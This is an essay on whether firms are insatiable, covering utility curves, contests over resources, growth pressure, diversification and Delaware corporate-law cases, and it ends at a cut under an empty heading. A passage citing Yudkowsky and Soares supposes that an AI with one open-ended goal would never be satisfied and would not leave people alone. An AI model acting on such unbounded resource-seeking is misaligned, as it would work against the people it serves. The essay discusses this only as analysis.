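# Are firms insatiable? Profit maximization, growth pressure and market selection

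## What it means for a firm to want without limit

A firm is an organization that buys labour, materials and equipment and sells what it makes with them. Economic theory usually treats firms as profit maximizers, meaning that they choose the actions with the highest expected present value of payments to their owners. A common and stronger view is that firms are insatiable, so no amount of money or market is ever enough for them. The difference matters most when the stakes are high, because a firm that is content with plenty will turn down risks and fights that an insatiable firm would accept.

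A company's owners, the shareholders, hold the residual claim, which means that whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else belongs to them. They elect the board of directors, which oversees the company and appoints its top managers. The managers run the company from day to day, and lenders supply money in return for interest and repayment. Smith (2004) points out in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* that contracts protect lenders and employees, while shareholders get few explicit promises and rely on their vote and on the managers' duty to act for them. Shareholders therefore gain from every extra dollar the company earns, while a lender gains nothing from earnings beyond what the company needs to repay its loan.

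### Three curves of value

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, distinguish resource-hungry values from "resource-satiable" ones, which a small part of a very rich economy could almost fully satisfy. Their example of a resource-satiable value is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, plus excellent health care. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 percent of it would cover the cost. With a resource-hungry value, extra resources keep adding value roughly in proportion to their amount. An example is the wish for as many happy people as possible to exist, since twice the resources can support about twice as many people.

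A graph makes this more exact. The horizontal axis shows an actor's resources, x, and the vertical axis shows the value it gets from them, u(x).

A fully resource-hungry actor's utility rises in a straight line with its resources, u(x) = x, so the thousandth million is worth as much to it as the first.

A logarithmic curve, u(x) = ln x, also rises forever, but more and more slowly, because each doubling adds the same amount of value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million.

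*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) contains an example of a bounded utility curve, meaning one with a ceiling, in a set of written principles for training AI agents to be cautious with their own money. The agent values a change of x dollars at u(x) = −exp(−αx), with α normally set at 0.01 per dollar. The first $100 then takes it 63 percent of the way to the ceiling, and the first $500 takes it more than 99 percent of the way. The principles also have the agent describe itself as "content with enough".

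*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) infers from empirical estimates of individuals' risk aversion that most people probably have utility curves that flatten faster than the logarithm. In the standard family of utility curves, any curve that does so has a ceiling. The paper also cautions that a few people with an exceptional appetite for risk may make the decision, in which case the typical person's curve is a poor guide. This caution applies to companies as well.

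An actor with logarithmic utility is hard to classify as insatiable or satiable. It would always take more if more were free, but like someone who has enough, it will not risk much of what it has to get more.

### A contest over 2,000 units

Suppose two parties hold 1 unit of resources each, and a new technology is about to raise the total to 2,000. They can take 1,000 each, or one of them can start a contest that gives it a 60% chance of ending up with 1,800 units and a 40% chance of ending up with 200.

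| Value curve | Value of equal split | Expected value of contest | Chance of winning above which it fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, u = x | 1,000 | 1,160 | 50% |
| Logarithmic, u = ln x | 6.91 | 6.62 | 73% |
| Bounded, u = 1 − exp(−x/100) | 1.00 | 0.95 | over 99.9% |

The linear actor fights, since its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1,800 + 0.4 × 200 = 1,160, more than the 1,000 it would get from the split. The logarithmic actor takes the split, because falling from 1,000 to 200 would lower its utility far more than rising to 1,800 would raise it. The bounded actor would fight only if it were nearly certain to win, because it already has almost everything it wants.

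In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) uses this sort of arithmetic to make the hopeful argument that great abundance should weaken the motive to fight over shares. If resources grow by only half, a party that takes 90 percent of the total leaves the other worse off than before. If they grow a thousandfold, even a party left with 10 percent is far better off than before. Taking everything is then worth only slightly more than taking a reasonable share, and a party that tries to take everything invites a fight that could wipe out its gains.

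The logarithm alone does not support his conclusion. On a logarithmic curve, 90 percent of the total is worth 0.59 more than 50 percent, whether the total is 3 units or 2,000, so a gamble over shares is equally attractive in a poor world and a rich one. A later written version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes something close to this in a note and appeals instead to how people see the choice from their present position, arguing that most would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a windfall of $100 million.

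The risk of losing the growth altogether is, I think it fair to say of the argument, what carries most of the weight.

Suppose two sides with 1 unit each can expand their total and split it evenly, or one side can try to take 90 percent. If the attempt fails, the expansion is lost and each side keeps its original 1 unit. When the total would grow from 2 to 3, an actor with logarithmic utility makes the attempt as long as the chance of failure is below 59 percent. When the total would grow to 2,000, that threshold falls to 8 percent. For an actor with linear utility, the threshold falls from 71 percent to 44 percent and stays there however much larger the total becomes.

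The written version also acknowledges that abundance does little for people who want power over others, and only somewhat more for those who want to rank above them. It assumes a single decision about the whole expansion, which fits companies badly. They mostly decide year by year, and each year's growth looks more like the 50 percent case than the thousandfold one.

An actor that values money linearly doesn't have to fight either. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two players who can agree on a division of $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum. If they value money linearly, the fight is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any division from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Some peaceful split is better for both sides whenever fighting costs anything. Fearon argues that fights still happen because the parties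 hide what they know about their own strength or cannot commit to a deal.

If fighting over the 2,000 units used up 50 units from each side, the two could settle only in a narrow range, with the stronger party getting between 1,110 and 1,210. If both had logarithmic utility and the same odds, the stronger party could get anywhere from about 750 to about 1,515, even if fighting used up nothing. So an actor with linear utility may well settle, but it holds out for more than half whenever it is more likely to win.

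### Valuing money, growing and having to grow

People who call companies insatiable tend to conflate three claims: that a firm values each additional dollar as much as the last, that it expands without end, and that it must expand to survive. Each claim needs separate evidence, and one can be true of a firm without the others being true.

Valuing money linearly is an attitude to gains and risks, and it doesn't determine how large a firm wants to be. Suppose a firm can sell any quantity of its product at $100 a unit, and making q units a year costs it $1,000 + q². Each further unit costs more than the last, perhaps because the firm has filled its best site and already hired the best workers. The fiftieth unit adds $99 to costs and the fifty-first adds $101. The firm therefore makes the most profit at 50 units, where it takes in $5,000, spends $3,500 and keeps $1,500. At 60 units the profit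 falls to $1,400, and at 100 units the firm loses $1,000.

If the owners of this firm want every dollar they can get, they should keep it at 50 units. Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation*, a review of theories about why economies grow, note that a firm grows through retained earnings, the profit that it keeps and reinvests. If its owners draw out all the profit, it can stay profitable year after year at the same size. Owners who still want more can invest their dividends in other businesses, so they can want unlimited money even if the firm has stopped growing.

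How much a firm can grow before it reaches its best size depends on the business. Another copy of a computer program costs almost nothing to make, so the number of willing customers limits sales long before rising costs do. A firm can also add new products, each with its own cost curve, and the example gives no reason to think it will run out of them soon.

A firm can also expand past the point that maximizes profit. Managers who cared most about size could push the firm in the example to 88 units before it made a loss, giving up nearly all of the owners' profit.

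The claim that a firm must expand to survive is about the firm's circumstances, whatever the people inside it want. Richters and Siemoneit say a firm is under a growth imperative when outside conditions force it to increase its economic efforts or face consequences that threaten its existence. They call weaker pressure a growth driver. Their definition of an imperative is strict, because many pressures push firms to grow without threatening their survival.

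In *Capitalism's Growth Imperative*, Gordon and Rosenthal (2000) argue that ordinary competition is enough to make firms grow to survive. Their model firm breaks even on average, but its profits swing unpredictably from year to year. Because it has no average profit to offset the bad years, its debts eventually grow so large that creditors close it down. They criticize mainstream theory for treating growth as a matter of preference.

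The model supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The firm in the model lacks a growing cushion of money, which it could build by paying its owners a little less, without making or selling more. Gordon and Rosenthal themselves report that policies aimed at growth produced it but did not improve the odds of survival. Richters and Siemoneit reject the model as implausible and side with the ecological economist Philip Lawn, who describes the law of survival as "profit or die", not "grow or die". They do find that firms are compelled to invest where new technology keeps making existing methods obsolete. This leaves open whether competition also weeds out firms that aim at something other than profit, and how many firms in practice settle for a result that is good enough.

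### One insatiable want among many

A firm rarely has just one goal. Its people may want steady jobs, a good name and a product they can be proud of. All of these wants may be satiable, but it doesn't follow that the firm is mostly satiable too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, reject that inference in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book. They note that a person's want for oxygen is satiable, and nobody with enough air keeps stockpiling canisters. But if the person also wants to keep improving the world, that one open-ended goal is enough to make their wants as a whole insatiable. Even a modest goal can become open-ended if the actor can never be certain of having achieved it, or wants to defend the result forever. Their argument is about AI, but it applies to anything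 that adds up its wants. A company that would be happy with its present profits may still want ever more reserves to make sure it keeps them.

The logic is sound, but it leaves open how much the actor would give up for the open-ended want. Suppose the bounded actor from the contest also has a weak linear want, worth 0.0001 per unit. It still refuses the same contest over 2,000 units, because the possible loss to its satiable wants outweighs the possible gain to the linear one. If every amount is a hundred times larger, even the loser ends up with 20,000 units. That is enough to meet the satiable wants completely, so only the linear want affects the choice, and the actor fights. Abundance can therefore work against Drexler's hope when an actor has mixed wants, because the satiable wants no longer give it a reason for caution.

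When an organization has many people, their wants must also be combined somehow. Smith shows that if a company follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk and never goes against a preference that all its shareholders share, its value curve must be a weighted sum of theirs. The objection then applies to the company too, because one shareholder with a straight-line curve and any weight at all leaves the company's curve without a ceiling. Hara and Kuzmics (2002) reach a related result for groups that share risks efficiently. Under certain conditions, such a group's attitude to risk moves from that of its most cautious member towards that of its least cautious as the total to be shared grows.

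In real companies, votes, contracts and vetoes can exclude a want altogether or let it override the rest, so the company's wants are not simply the sum of everyone's. A founder who is content with a small firm and holds most of the votes can keep it small even if the other shareholders want growth, though they can sell their shares and invest elsewhere. A company will also keep seeking more if the people who can replace its directors want it to, even if the staff, the lenders and most of the managers are satisfied.

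## Why companies are expected to weigh money linearly

Most shareholders are people, or funds that hold shares on people's behalf, and most people benefit less from their second million dollars than from their first. Finance theorists nevertheless say that the companies these people own should value every dollar equally. As Smith describes their position, a firm should maximize its market value and be neutral towards any risk that is unrelated to the wider economy. Being neutral means judging a gamble only by its expected value, as an actor who values money linearly does. The argument for why a company should value money linearly when its owners don't begins with an owner who faces no risk.

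### The mine, the farm and the forest

*The Theory of Interest* (1930), by the economist Irving Fisher, gives the example of a landowner who can farm a piece of land, plant a forest on it or dig a mine. The farm brings in $450 a year forever. The forest brings in nothing for two years, $300 in the third year, $400 in the fourth and $500 a year after that. The mine brings in $2,000 in its first year and $200 less each following year, until it runs out after ten years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the present value is $9,000 for the farm, $8,820 for the forest and $9,110 for the mine.

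In Fisher's example, even an owner who wants a steady income does better with the mine than with the farm, by lending out the surplus from the early years. In the first year the owner keeps $455.50 and lends the other $1,544.50. By the time the mine is empty, the owner has $9,110 out on loan, which yields $455.50 a year permanently, $5.50 more than the farm. An owner who prefers the forest's pattern of income can copy it by lending on a different schedule, and ends up with $516 a year where the forest would have paid $500.

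So owners with different tastes all choose the mine. Economists call this result Fisher separation, because it separates the choice of investment from the choice of when to spend. A manager can pick the project with the highest present value without knowing anything about the owners, as Smith (1996) points out in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets*. The proof requires that everyone can borrow and lend freely at the same rate.

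Fisher's example shows that a higher present value is never worse for an owner, however little that owner cares about extra money. But the three incomes in the example are certain, so it doesn't show that a company should treat gambles linearly. The proof extends to risky projects if owners can trade securities that cover every risk a project carries. *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems* (Satterthwaite, 1981) describes work showing that shareholders with different attitudes to risk would then agree on what the company should do. Real markets cover far fewer risks. An oil company can use futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in the oil price, but nobody sells a contract on how much its new well will produce.

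### Many small stakes

For risks like the new well, the argument relies on diversification. Suppose a project is equally likely to earn $300 million or lose $200 million, so its expected gain is $50 million. The table shows the certain sum that owners with logarithmic utility would find as good as the project.

| Owners | Each owner's gain or loss | Worth to all owners together |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with $500 million | +$300 million or −$200 million | −$10.1 million |
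| 10,000, with $500,000 each | +$30,000 or −$20,000 | +$43.8 million |
| 1,000,000, with $500,000 each | +$300 or −$200 | +$49.9 million |

The sole owner turns the project down, while the million small owners value it at almost exactly its expected gain. Their utility curves have the same shape as the sole owner's, but each has staked only a tiny part of their wealth, and any short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

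An owner's cost of bearing the risk of a small gamble is roughly s²σ²/(2ρ), where s is the owner's share, σ² is the gamble's variance and ρ is the owner's risk tolerance. Halving the share cuts the cost to a quarter. If n identical owners each hold 1/n of the gamble, their total cost is roughly σ²/(2ρn), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Smith applies this to companies. A person's risk tolerance is roughly the largest sum r for which they would accept an even chance of winning r or losing half of r. Shareholders would like the company's risk tolerance to equal their own divided by their share of the company. Someone with a tolerance of $100,000 who owns a millionth of a company would therefore want it to have a tolerance of $100 billion.

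In practice companies are more risk-averse. One rule of thumb among consultants who advise on such decisions sets a company's risk tolerance at about a fifth of its market value. A company worth $10 billion would then be barely willing to accept an even chance of winning $2 billion or losing $1 billion. Smith concludes that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should tolerate much more risk than this. I read that as evidence that weighing money linearly is partly a recommendation, which companies follow only up to a point.

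Diversification depends on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) note in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that without this rule, each extra holding would give investors another way to lose everything, so they would own shares in only a few companies and watch them closely. With limited liability, managers serve diversified investors by accepting every project with a positive net present value, including very uncertain ones such as new products.

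### When lenders carry the loss

Limited liability can also make shareholders risk-seeking, so that they favour bets that lose money on average. Suppose a firm has assets worth 100 and owes lenders 60. It can stake everything on a bet that leaves it with assets worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances.

| | Without the bet | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | Expected value with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
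| Whole firm | 100 | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Lenders | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Shareholders | 40 | 120 | 0 | 60 |

The bet lowers the firm's expected value by 10, but the shareholders gain 20 because the lenders lose 30. Shareholders who care only about expected value would take the bet at any chance of success above one in three. At one in three, the firm's total expected value would fall to 60.

Lenders can anticipate this bet, and if they do, they will demand a promise of 120 in return for the same 60, since they will collect only half the time. The shareholders' expected value then falls to 30, below the 40 they would have without the bet. The shareholders do better by promising not to gamble, and Easterbrook and Fischel observe that bond contracts commonly contain detailed limits of this kind. They conclude that lenders, employees and suppliers who sell on credit are paid in advance for the risks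 they run.

People whom a company injures by accident have no contract with it, so they can't charge it for the risk. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that these people bear some uncompensated risk, but think insurance keeps it small. They add that anyone with too few assets to cover the harm they might do has the same incentive to take risks, with or without limited liability. The incentive is weak in a company with little debt and no prospect of ruinous damages, and the firm in the example would refuse the bet if it had no debt.

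### Owners who hold the competitors too

The argument so far assumes that owners' only link with the company is the money it pays them, but many have other links. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, note that a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars may prefer low prices to high profits, and one who works at General Motors may prefer high wages.

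A diversified shareholder also owns shares in the company's competitors, and so can lose from a decision that makes the company money. If an airline spends $20 million to take $30 million of profit from a rival, it gains $10 million. But someone who owns the same fraction of both airlines is worse off, because the two together have lost $20 million.

The same applies to the contest over 2,000 units in which one party gets 1,800 and the other gets 200. An investor who owns half of each party receives 1,000 whoever wins, so anything the parties spend on fighting is a loss to that investor.

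Economists call this pattern common ownership. According to Hart and Zingales, managers who served such owners would maximize the combined value of competing firms and avoid some wasteful conflicts. But the managers might also exploit a joint monopoly without making an agreement, so antitrust authorities would have nothing to prosecute.

The theory is weakest in explaining how the owners' interest would influence the manager who sets the fares. Long before the current debate, Easterbrook and Fischel argued that diversified investors have neither the expertise nor the incentive to monitor managers. An investor who owns only one of the airlines also wants the $10 million. Common ownership gives many shareholders a reason to prefer that companies compete less, but that is weak evidence that companies do so. Even if they did, their common owners would still want the largest possible combined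 profit.

### Shareholder welfare and market value

Owners may also care about things other than money. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should run a company as its owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Owners who want to do good can then spend their dividends on it. Hart and Zingales agree that a company should serve its owners, but argue that this arrangement works only if the owners can undo the company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about such killings may achieve less by spending the profits on gun control than by having Walmart stop the sales.

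In their numerical example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or make $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage. A shareholder who gives harm to others a weight λ, between 0 and 1, compares 100 with 150 − 60λ. Anyone with λ above 5/6 votes for the clean option, even though it lowers the company's market value by a third.

The same shareholder may still help a polluter take over the company. Suppose the company is worth $100 clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder offers $120 for it, planning to pay only $110 to anyone who holds out. If the bid succeeds, a small shareholder is better off having sold at $120. If it fails, the shareholder can still sell to the bidder at $120 and buy back at $100. One small holding almost never decides the outcome, so even shareholders who dislike pollution sell, and the bidder makes $30 by polluting. A buyer who wants to clean up a polluting company can't profit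 in the same way, because they would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift".

They think the drift is weaker than it once was, because American legal decisions and takeover defences now make such bids difficult without a shareholder vote. But institutional investors hold most of the votes. By the time of the 2017 paper, they owned 60 percent of publicly traded shares, while households owned 27 percent, down from 80 percent when Friedman wrote. A fund manager who believes that the job is to maximize returns may vote for pollution on behalf of savers who would have voted against it. However, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report a dramatic increase in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for measures that may reduce market value.

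In an industry with a few strong rivals, if a company adopts a cleaner but costlier method, a competitor using a dirty one may take the whole market and do more damage than the company would have done. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is then acceptable for the company to do the harm itself, but they leave the question open.

These other aims count against some ways of making money, but they don't make the company resource-satiable. In the Hart and Zingales model, shareholders weigh both profit and harm linearly, so a large enough profit always outweighs the harm. If the dirty option made $200 instead of $150, even a shareholder who cared as much about the pollution as about the money would vote for it.

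### A gamble on the whole economy

Diversification reduces risks that hit one company but not others. Suppose a company's project has an even chance of doubling everyone's wealth or cutting it by 60 percent. The expected gain is 20 percent, so a company that valued money linearly would go ahead. An owner with logarithmic utility would find the gamble as bad as a certain loss of about 11 percent. Adding more owners doesn't help, because each could still lose 60 percent of their wealth. Fisher noticed a similar limit to his own argument, which is that society as a whole cannot borrow or lend, "since there is no one outside to trade with".

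Finance theory allows for part of this. Investors pay less for shares that do badly when everything else does, so a company that maximizes its market value will avoid some economy-wide risks. But Smith finds that market prices generally misstate shareholders' interests in risky projects, and that a company following them can pass over an option that would be better for its shareholders. Prices offer no guidance on the very worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because no security would pay anyone afterward.

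In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) works out how much of that last risk people should accept. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones says the risk figures are made up. The growth and the danger arrive at once, so the number of years stands for how heavily people use the technology.

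People should keep using the AI until the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's average consumption reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which here is 10. Jones puts the current American ratio at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With logarithmic utility, the ratio reaches 10 only after consumption grows 55-fold. That takes 40 years of AI use, over which the chance of extinction is one in three.

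Jones then varies γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, and any higher γ puts a ceiling on utility. With a γ of 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the cumulative risk has reached 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, they should not start, even with logarithmic utility.

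For an actor with linear utility, a year of life is worth one year of consumption, however rich the actor becomes. Such an actor would start using the technology at any annual extinction risk below 10 percent and never stop. After 300 years of use at a 1 percent annual risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would be 95 percent, and the expected value would still be rising.

A company that strictly maximized expected payments to its owners would reason in the same way if those payments grew with the economy. It would count extinction as a payment of zero, the same as an ordinary bankruptcy. The people who run companies also want to stay alive, and few would follow the rule that far.

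In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In two of the columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
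|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon get close to the ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones also notes that people who are already rich should be less willing to gamble. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes twice the American average values a year of life at 13 times their own yearly consumption, so in the simpler model they would refuse the AI even at a risk of 1 percent a year. Large shareholders are mostly people of this kind.

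At $80,000 of spending a year, the multiple of 13 makes one year of such a person's life worth about $1 million.

Later writers have mostly argued about the inputs. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports another estimate by Jones, that it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. The paper objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. An online extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, adds the option of pausing first. An August 2025 correction to the extension showed that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

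In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that, for people alive today, building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the chance of a longer life, including in versions of his models where extra years of healthy life have diminishing value. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

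Bostrom's case for speed depends on the years of life people would gain, and Jones's case for caution depends on the years they would lose. A company that maximizes profit counts the gained years only as far as it can charge for them, and the lost years hardly at all. A shareholder who objects can sell, but someone who minds less will buy the shares, and the seller will still be exposed to the effects of what the company does.

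## What company law asks of directors

American courts expect directors to work for the shareholders' benefit, but they seldom check how hard directors pursue it. In practice, this is looser than the duty many people believe directors have, which is to make as much profit as they can. Under that duty, a board could not settle for enough profit even if every director wanted to.

### Ford's surplus

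The most famous statement of the duty comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, and the Dodge brothers owned 10 percent. The company made nearly $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held almost $54 million in cash and bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Ford now announced that shareholders would get only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year. The rest would go into a smelter and a near-duplicate of the existing plant. Ford also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The company could have sold at least 600,000 cars at the old price, so the cut would cost it at least $48 million a year.

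Ford said that he wanted to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. The judges gathered from his testimony that he thought the company had made too much money. They answered that a corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. They calculated that the company could have set aside the full cost of Ford's building plans and still had nearly $30 million, and they upheld an order to pay a special dividend.

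But the judges let the expansion and the lower prices stand. Judges are not business experts, they wrote, and Ford could raise his prices again whenever he liked. Ford seems to have been satisfied with his profits but wanted to make more cars and employ more workers, while the Dodges wanted their share of the profits paid out. The ruling therefore favoured profit over growth, but only by requiring a dividend.

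Ford may have been less philanthropic than he sounded. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a very profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge factory. Rhee (2023) calls the court's statement about profit a gratuitous remark. A Michigan ruling also does not bind courts in Delaware, the leading state for incorporation in the United States.

### Revlon's auction

Delaware's Supreme Court has required directors to get the highest price for shareholders, but only in a particular situation. Moore (1986) explained in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* why the court blocked a deal that the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had made during a takeover fight.

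A smaller company, Pantry Pride, had offered $45 a share. The board thought this far too low and adopted a "poison pill", which gives the other shareholders special rights that make a hostile purchase very expensive. It also swapped 10 million shares for notes, a form of debt, with terms that limited new borrowing and asset sales. Pantry Pride kept raising its bid, and the board turned to a friendlier buyer, Forstmann Little. The board agreed to waive the notes' protective terms to make that sale possible. The notes fell from about 100 to 87.50, and noteholders threatened to sue.

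Forstmann then offered $57.25 a share, a dollar more than Pantry Pride's offer, and promised to support the value of the notes. In return, Revlon agreed not to negotiate with anyone else. If another bidder got 40 percent of the shares, Forstmann could buy two Revlon divisions for $100 million to $175 million less than the board's bankers thought they were worth.

The court accepted the poison pill, which had helped push up the bids, but rejected the Forstmann deal. Once a break-up was inevitable, Moore wrote, the directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". The directors owed the noteholders nothing beyond their contract. A board may consider other groups before an auction if doing so has some rationally related benefit for shareholders, but once the auction begins it may not favour those groups at the shareholders' expense.

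The duty is strict because a sale produces a price that a judge can compare with other bids, while a company that plans to stay in business as it is has no such price. Revlon's directors could have run the company for years at a modest profit without coming under this duty.

### Craigslist's free listings

*eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010) is the closest a Delaware court has come to judging a company that was content with what it earned. Craigslist ran the most popular classified advertising site in the United States from an old Victorian house in San Francisco, with about 34 employees. It charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. It sold no advertising space to other companies and made no great effort to maximize profit or monitor its market share.

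Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, liked it that way. A third shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, had been demanding more paid services since 2002 and eventually put his shares up for sale. In 2004 the auction company eBay paid $32 million for his 28.4 percent stake. Knowlton received $16 million of this, and Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each.

After eBay launched a competing site in 2007, the two men took three steps against it:

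- They adopted a poison pill that stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block.
- They spread the directors' elections over different years, so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself.
- They offered one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave Craigslist the first right to buy. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted, eBay refused, and its stake fell to 24.9 percent.

Chandler cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the election change stand. The two men had defended the pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, but Chandler found that their real aim was to punish eBay. He added that directors can't use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximizing shareholders' wealth. He reasoned that Craigslist was a for-profit corporation that had taken eBay's money, so its directors had to promote the company's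 value for its shareholders.

Chandler ruled that Newmark and Buckmaster could not use their powers as directors to bind future owners to their own preferences at eBay's expense. This is narrower than a ban on companies like Craigslist, which is how the ruling is often read. He did not order the site to charge for anything. He noted that the two men could keep its culture as long as they held a majority, and that nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders.

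### What judges leave to the board

The business judgment rule shields most business decisions from this much scrutiny. Courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption will normally lose, however badly the decision turned out.

In a 2025 speech, *Back to Basics* (Will, 2026), Lori Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, said the court asks only whether the directors were faithful and informed. Judges lack the training to say which strategy was right, and directors who faced a lawsuit over every failed venture would stop taking risks. She presents this rule as a deliberate choice of innovation and growth over caution. That fits the interests of diversified shareholders, who want companies to take more risk than managers usually do. The rule also protects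 a board that decides, after proper thought, to take less risk.

If a company can afford to raise wages by $50 million a year, and its directors reasonably believe that better pay will reduce turnover and improve service, no court will test their forecast. Chandler named higher wages, charitable gifts and promoting a particular corporate culture as choices that judges will not question when directors can rationally connect them with shareholder value. Ford and the Craigslist directors got into legal trouble partly because they hardly tried to make that connection. If Ford had been a more guarded witness, he might have defended much of what he did as a plan to win customers and keep good workers.

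### The argument over the duty

Friedman argued in 1970 that executives have a moral duty to run a company as its owners wish, because they are the owners' employees. He said that owners generally want as much money as possible, but his argument also allows for owners who want something else.

Leo Strine, who led Delaware's Court of Chancery and later its Supreme Court, wrote in a 2012 article that the duty of loyalty requires directors to pursue a good-faith strategy of maximizing profits for stockholders (quoted in Rhee 2018). Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, calls it absurd to deny that directors must serve the stockholders and says the Delaware Supreme Court settled the matter long ago. Will agrees that the duty runs to stockholders, writing that other groups' interests "can be a means, but not an end". She argues that a board that could justify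 any decision by pointing to some group that gained from it would be accountable to no one.

The law professor Lynn Stout concluded from reading cases that American law doesn't require companies to maximize share price or shareholder wealth. In *The myth of governing for shareholder value*, she recalls learning as a student in the early 1980s that corporations exist to maximize shareholder value, and later teaching this herself. She thought law schools should stop teaching Dodge v. Ford, which she saw as a dispute about how a controlling shareholder may treat a minority. *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, replies to her but accepts that she chose her target well because the case has had so much influence.

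Much of the disagreement is about what "require" means. Strine, Miller and Will are right that a Delaware director may not openly put somebody else's interests above the shareholders'. Stout is also right that, outside a sale of the company, no court will make directors find and follow the most profitable strategy. An honest board can choose a safe 6 percent return over a risky 12 percent without penalty. Its legal position would be weaker if it announced that shareholders had received enough and that any further gains would go to the public. The duty doesn't end once shareholders have earned a certain amount, but it lets the board decide how fast and how hard to pursue their gain.

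By default, directors also owe their duty to shareholders as investors in the particular company, and need not consider shareholders' stakes in its competitors. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder of Meta argued that directors should serve diversified investors, who lose when one company profits at the expense of their other holdings. The Court of Chancery was sceptical. It worried about having to judge whether directors' actions had harmed the economy as a whole, and suggested that companies wanting such a duty could tailor their charters.

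### Delaware's changes of 2025

In March 2025 Delaware's Senate Bill 21 made it harder to win lawsuits over transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a personal interest, such as a company's purchase of assets from its largest owner. Courts had been reviewing many of these transactions for "entire fairness", a demanding test of both price and process. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the unease that followed when the *Match Group* decision extended that review.

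The bill created safe harbours, which protect the people involved in a deal from damages and from court orders undoing it if the deal's approval meets the statute's conditions. For a deal with a controlling shareholder, Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to get approval from an informed committee of disinterested directors, disinterested minority shareholders, or both. The bill also limits shareholders' demands to inspect company records, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) notes, and lawsuits often start from those records.

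Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the law after the company bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld both the safe harbours and their application to past deals. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state, says legislators acted amid concern that companies would move their legal homes elsewhere.

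Directors are still supposed to serve the same people, but this gives minority shareholders fewer ways to enforce that duty against a controlling owner, whether he wants to enrich himself or, like Ford, to spend the company's money on something else.

### Pressure without lawsuits

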